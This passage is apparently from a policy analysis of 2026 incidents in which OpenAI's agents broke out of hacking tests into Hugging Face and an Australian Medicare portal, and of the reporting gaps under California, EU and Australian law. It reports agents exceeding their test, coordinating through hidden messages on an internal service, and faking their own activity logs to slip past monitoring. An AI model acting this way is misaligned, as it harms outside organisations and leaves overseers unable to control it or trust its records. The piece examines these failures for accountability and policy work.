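| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the intruder had affected its data |
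| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its tests to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim of a break-in that its own agents had carried out. It learned the answer three days later, when its staff found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had saved. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response.

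In its first public statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity and Hugging Face's team with stopping it on Hugging Face's servers. Both teams did so, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI made the connection. The statement also left out the warnings from May, June and early July, which OpenAI disclosed in August.

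### The Medicare breach

The other break-in began when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then got into the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct much of what followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, adds some later dates.

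| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email in a daily check of a public inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency |
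| About 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details |

OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

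### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

The most important warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff investigating that day's alert found that agents in a hacking test were leaving messages for each other on an internal service and using it to move around the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. When the same service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the messages or understand how much the agents were cooperating.

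OpenAI's tools had therefore recorded the evidence, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. This failure differs from the missing logs in the earlier worked example, and adding reviewers might not fix it. The internal team, auditor and board committee in September's White House accord could have helped on 27 June only if the on-call staff had passed on the alert.

OpenAI also had a better monitor that it was not using on these tests. It later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the intrusion and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new evaluation, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. OpenAI knew by then what to look for, so these results may overstate how well its safeguards work. Still, they suggest that the company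 monitored its customers' use of its models more carefully than its own tests, although the tests posed the greater danger to outsiders.

OpenAI's August report is unusually frank, and no law obviously required the company to publish it. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published an independent investigation the same day. However, Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. That period began a month after the first warning and ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to the agents, so the investigation can't establish what managers should have known or when.

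METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is a strong reason for auditors to use some evidence that the monitored system can't edit, such as network records held elsewhere.

The Medicare breach went unnoticed until the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search billions of old training and test runs. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion into its systems, OpenAI might have searched much later or never, and Australia might still not know about the breach.

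### California's reporting threshold

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The text of the law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
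- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody, and there is no sign that the damage came near the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. Deception is the remaining ground on which the law could apply. The law excludes evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED reports that this exclusion expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and faking logs was not part of the task.

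One can therefore reasonably argue that the intrusion was reportable, if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services evidently read the law differently. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all of AI companies' cybersecurity incidents. That is a sensible general aim, but hundreds of agents attacking another company together is hardly a routine security problem.

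A report under SB 53 would have given California little warning anyway. The law allows 15 days from discovery, so a report counted from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company made the incident public. A rule that also covered agents escaping their controls inside a company would have been more useful. Counted from the alert of 27 June, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 30 June, before the intrusion started. Even with an earlier report, California had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests.

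State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the tougher bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. The yearly outside audits it required might have revealed that OpenAI ran its riskiest tests with its weakest monitoring, but they probably would not have changed what the on-call staff did on one day in June.

### What the European Union learned, and from whom

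The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai. Some authorities may have heard more than the public, because OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies.

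The explanation lies partly in the timing of the Commission's powers and partly in the scope of the AI Act. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI could therefore argue that it owed the EU no report, though the role of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that argument. The Commission could settle the question for future incidents by stating how the reporting duty applies to models that a company uses only internally.

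Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. It also asked how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. These are the right questions, but four months after the Hugging Face intrusion the Commission still relied on the companies for a basic count of incidents.

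Meanwhile, journalists had found a case in the EU. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Australia's late notice

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the Medicare breach. It apparently had not found the breach during the first 55 days. Its security team knew about the breach for at least the last 29 days, while the Australian government was still unaware of it.

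A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period, after OpenAI discovered the breach. If Australia had copied California's 15-day deadline and applied it to this kind of breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August. With New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have had to report by 15 August. Neither rule would have made OpenAI find the breach sooner, because both deadlines run from discovery.

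OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared its early findings. It had shared early findings with Hugging Face on the day it linked the intrusion there to its agents. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had much less to gain from waiting.

The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and the message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks but not for identifying something this new, so officials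 did not consider the wider implications early enough. A legal duty to report would work better if the law also named an office that had to read the reports and act on them.

Political pressure quickly drew a response from OpenAI. On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said publicly that the company had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June and set up a local taskforce (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times,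 *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

Binding rules are taking longer. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering compulsory reporting with deadlines and examining options for a "failure to prevent" offence. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting them creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

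A failure-to-prevent offence would suit this kind of case, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. In an AI version, courts could use voluntary standards to help decide which procedures were adequate.

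### The class action

Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for a regulator. In the class action over the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against unauthorised computer access. The law applies to anyone who knowingly gets into a computer system without permission, and lets the owner of the system or its data sue for losses. The claim would be fairly simple if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face on the company's orders, but OpenAI's agents did it, and there is no evidence that any employee told them to.

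Another California statute, AB 316, looks more useful than SB 53 for the plaintiffs' argument that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Since January 2026, it has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Even without that defence, the plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is difficult because the company didn't realise what had happened until 20 July. The warning of 27 June may help them, but it concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face's. They also have to show that the intrusion caused them a loss. A negligence claim would avoid the need to prove knowledge, because a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

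Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case could reveal what OpenAI knew in May and June, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate. If it gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question staff under oath. California's attorney general may obtain some of the same evidence in his separate lawsuit. But OpenAI could settle first or persuade a judge to keep much of the material confidential.

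### The cases nobody has found

Both incidents are known only because somebody noticed them and made them public, so they cannot show how often AI agents break into outside systems. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days.

The number of published incidents is also a poor way to compare developers. Suppose one developer's agents cause 20 break-ins and it finds half of them, while another's cause 100 and it finds a tenth. If both publish everything they find, each reports ten, and the public can't tell that the first developer is safer and monitors its agents better. A developer that never looks would report none and appear safest. OpenAI's list may be long partly because it searched so many old runs.

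Reporting duties that start when a developer discovers an incident make this worse unless they also require developers to look for incidents, as the EU's code does. Legislators could also require victims to report, but in Australia that would have achieved nothing until OpenAI's email arrived.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that try to get around a developer's own security.

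The change would close the most obvious gap in SB 53, because an incident would count even if nobody was injured. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins both seem to fit OpenAI's definition. The events of 27 June fit it less clearly, because the agents were then attacking OpenAI's own systems. A good amendment would cover those events too, since they offered the best chance to prevent the later intrusion.

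Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of agent hacks on 3 August, before OpenAI did. OpenAI had also opposed the vetoed bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found "a little funny". Calvin still welcomed OpenAI's request, because policymakers are not used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release.

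OpenAI's conduct that month is a better reason for scepticism. Its security team had already documented the Medicare breach, the kind of incident OpenAI wanted the law to cover, when the company made the request, but it waited another 20 days to tell Australia.

OpenAI made some changes without waiting for a law. It paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. It also began isolating its tests more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. Its competitors don't have to do the same. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

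OpenAI's request reached California in the last days of its legislative session. In December legislators were still proposing ways to strengthen SB 53.
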